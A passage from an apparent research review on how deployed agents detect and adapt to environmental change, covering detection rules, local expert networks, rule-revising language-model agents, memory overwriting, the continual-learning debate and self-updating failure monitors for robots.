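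The evidence for the detection rule is weaker, because the paper reports no false alarm rate. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, each measure would cross three standard deviations on 0.27% of normal steps, or once every 19 seconds for the car, which acts 20 times a second. Real errors come in clusters, so separate alarms would be rarer. The rule can also miss changes. With socks on the car's wheels, the prediction error for its rate of turning rose clearly, but the average error over all readings hardly moved. A running average also follows slow drift, so gradual wear might never trigger an alarm.

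### Knowing that something changed but not what to do

*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) found that adapting to a mismatch was harder than detecting it for a simulated walker that sees only camera images. When Zhao made the walker's torso three or five times as heavy, a simple detector distinguished the changed walker from the normal one with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The detector also recognised weights that Zhao had not used to set it up.

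Finding better actions was much harder. When Zhao trained the controller further on the heavier walker, its score under normal conditions fell by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another. Adding one correction network for all situations lowered the score under normal conditions by 410 points.

Zhao's own method leaves the controller unchanged and adds *local experts*, small networks that each correct the controller's action for one kind of change:

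$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + \Delta a_t$$

Each expert trains on pairs of actions from the changed environment, where one action led to a higher return than the other, and learns to shift the controller's action towards the better one. No expert acts when the images look normal, and performance under normal conditions did not change significantly.

The experts raised the return by 5 to 8 points in all four tests with heavier torsos. The improvement is statistically clear, but the controller had averaged only about 26 points with the extra weight, compared with 976 when Zhao doubled the joint damping, a change it could handle. Even with an expert, the heavier walker failed almost completely. The result is stronger evidence for Zhao's claim that adaptation is hard than for the proposed solution.

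With weaker motors, an expert lowered the average score by 17 points, though the drop was only marginally significant. The controller's scores had varied so much from episode to episode that the difference between "better" and "worse" actions was mostly chance. The experts also need training data from each kind of change, so they can't be trained in advance for a change nobody has seen.

### Rules and memories that an agent can overwrite

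Some agents can adapt without changing their weights. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around a frozen language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent has no value function, but its list of rules can go out of date in the same way. Each rule gives the result of an action under a certain condition. A rule can guide decisions only after tests in at least two episodes with different objects have confirmed it. If later evidence contradicts the rule, the agent narrows or retires it.

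In their MiniGrid task, the agent has 24 steps to open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but doesn't open it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent isn't told about the switch.

| Version of the task | EvoBelief, before and after the switch | Same model without learned rules, before and after |
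|---|---|---|
| The box can be lifted only with the door shut and empty hands | 62%, then 95% | 0%, then 0% |
| The door needs a second toggle with empty hands | 78%, then 82% | 2%, then 0% |
| Control version with fewer surprises | 83%, then 78% | 48%, then 50% |

The agent without learned rules did about equally well before and after the switch, but only because it had never learned to rely on the blue key. EvoBelief's own results in the two periods are more informative, and show that it replaced the outdated rule and recovered. This depended on deliberate experiments, and when Wang and colleagues turned them off, EvoBelief did no better than the language model alone. They note that outside a text-based simulation, such experiments could be expensive or irreversible and might need limits on risk or a person's approval.

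A neural network with memory could make the same adjustment, if training has taught it to discard old information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov et al., 2026) tested this in the Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors. A signal at the start of each corridor shows whether to turn left or right at the end of that corridor, and replaces the previous signal. In mazes with ten corridors, each of random length up to ten steps, a PPO agent with an LSTM (a recurrent network with a gate that learns what to forget) succeeded in every episode. Agents with three other kinds of memory, including a transformer, succeeded in at most 1% of episodes.

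The transformer also did no better than guessing when the maze had a single corridor of fixed length, so its failure isn't specific to overwriting. Two more results support the role of the gate. A recurrent network without gates did worse than the LSTM, and a design in which memories fade at preset rates matched the LSTM in most mazes with corridors of equal length but failed when the lengths varied.

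Color-Cubes is a harder task in which the agent has to find coloured cubes that sometimes jump to new positions, so it must update some memories and keep others. All the agents scored zero in both versions with several cubes, although three agents always succeeded with one cube. The Endless T-Maze is easier than a jammed door in one respect, because the new signal shows the agent that the old one no longer applies.

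### Should a deployed agent ever stop learning?

All these methods revise the agent only after a sign of change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents should learn all the time. They say that real environments are too complex for any agent to master in training, and that the agent's own actions, outside events, new goals and unforeseen situations keep changing them. If a reliable reward still arrives after deployment, freezing the policy wastes it. They exempt cases where a fixed policy is already optimal, such as a program that has solved checkers, and cases without a trustworthy reward.

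The main examples are commercial. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers learns from each outcome and has brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor, a code editor, updates its code suggestions every one and a half to two hours. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28%.

Both companies get an enormous amount of feedback, and a single mistake does them little harm. A robot at a jammed door gets no reward, and trying new actions can break things. An agent that kept learning also wouldn't discover an opened wall panel unless it explored, as Dyna-Q+ did.

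The case against continual learning has three main parts:

- **Forgetting:** New training can damage old skills, as it did in Zhao's fine-tuning experiment.
- **Unsafe exploration:** An agent that learns from its own mistakes first has to make them.
- **Certification:** Engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before they release it, but every update produces a policy they haven't tested. A team that released an update every two hours would have to certify twelve policies a day.

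Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes unless people intervene, which has its own risks. They recommend continuous testing and a fallback policy that can take over if the learning agent behaves unexpectedly. Lyft tested its system by alternating between policies.

Their reply shows that freezing a policy is risky, but it doesn't show that continued learning is less risky. The better choice probably depends on how serious a mistake would be. Continued learning during deployment makes sense for code suggestions, but a machine that works near people should probably stop after an alarm and retrain in simulation or under supervision.

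### Monitors that keep learning

It is also possible to freeze the policy and let only its monitor learn. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) do this for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their monitor, SFF, uses a neural network to predict whether a run will fail. After each run, it adjusts only the network's last layer, $\theta$. Apart from a small stabilising term, it minimises

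$$\sum_k \frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k}\sum_{c}\left(y_k-\theta^{\mathsf T}z_c\right)^2 + a\,\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $e$ is the latest run, $y_k$ is 1 if run $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and $z_c$ holds the network's features at each of run $k$'s $n_k$ decision points. The factor $\rho$, just below 1, slowly reduces the weight of old runs. The last term keeps $\theta$ close to the original layer $\bar\theta$ while there are few outcomes to learn from.

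The alarm threshold moves only after successful runs, since only those can produce false alarms. A false alarm raises it by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the two balance at one false alarm in ten successes. In simulation, the false alarm rate stayed close to this 10% target, except when lighting and objects changed together, which raised it to between 19% and 37%.

Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, in which the task or the version of the policy changed without notice. After the change, the frozen monitor's AUROC was 0.536, close to guessing, and SFF's was 0.656. Both scored 0.53 over the first ten runs, but in runs 21 to 30 SFF reached 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the frozen monitor. These changes also replaced the robot's policy, which an operator would normally know about. A monitor reset at the right moment scored 0.613,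 only about 0.04 below SFF.

Learning lowers performance when nothing has changed. Before the switch, SFF scored 0.56 on the real recordings, while the frozen monitor scored 0.62. In simulation, learning lowered the score by at most 0.038 before the first change.

SFF also requires the outcome of each run. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the run would have failed, so the monitor has no outcome to learn from in the runs it flagged.
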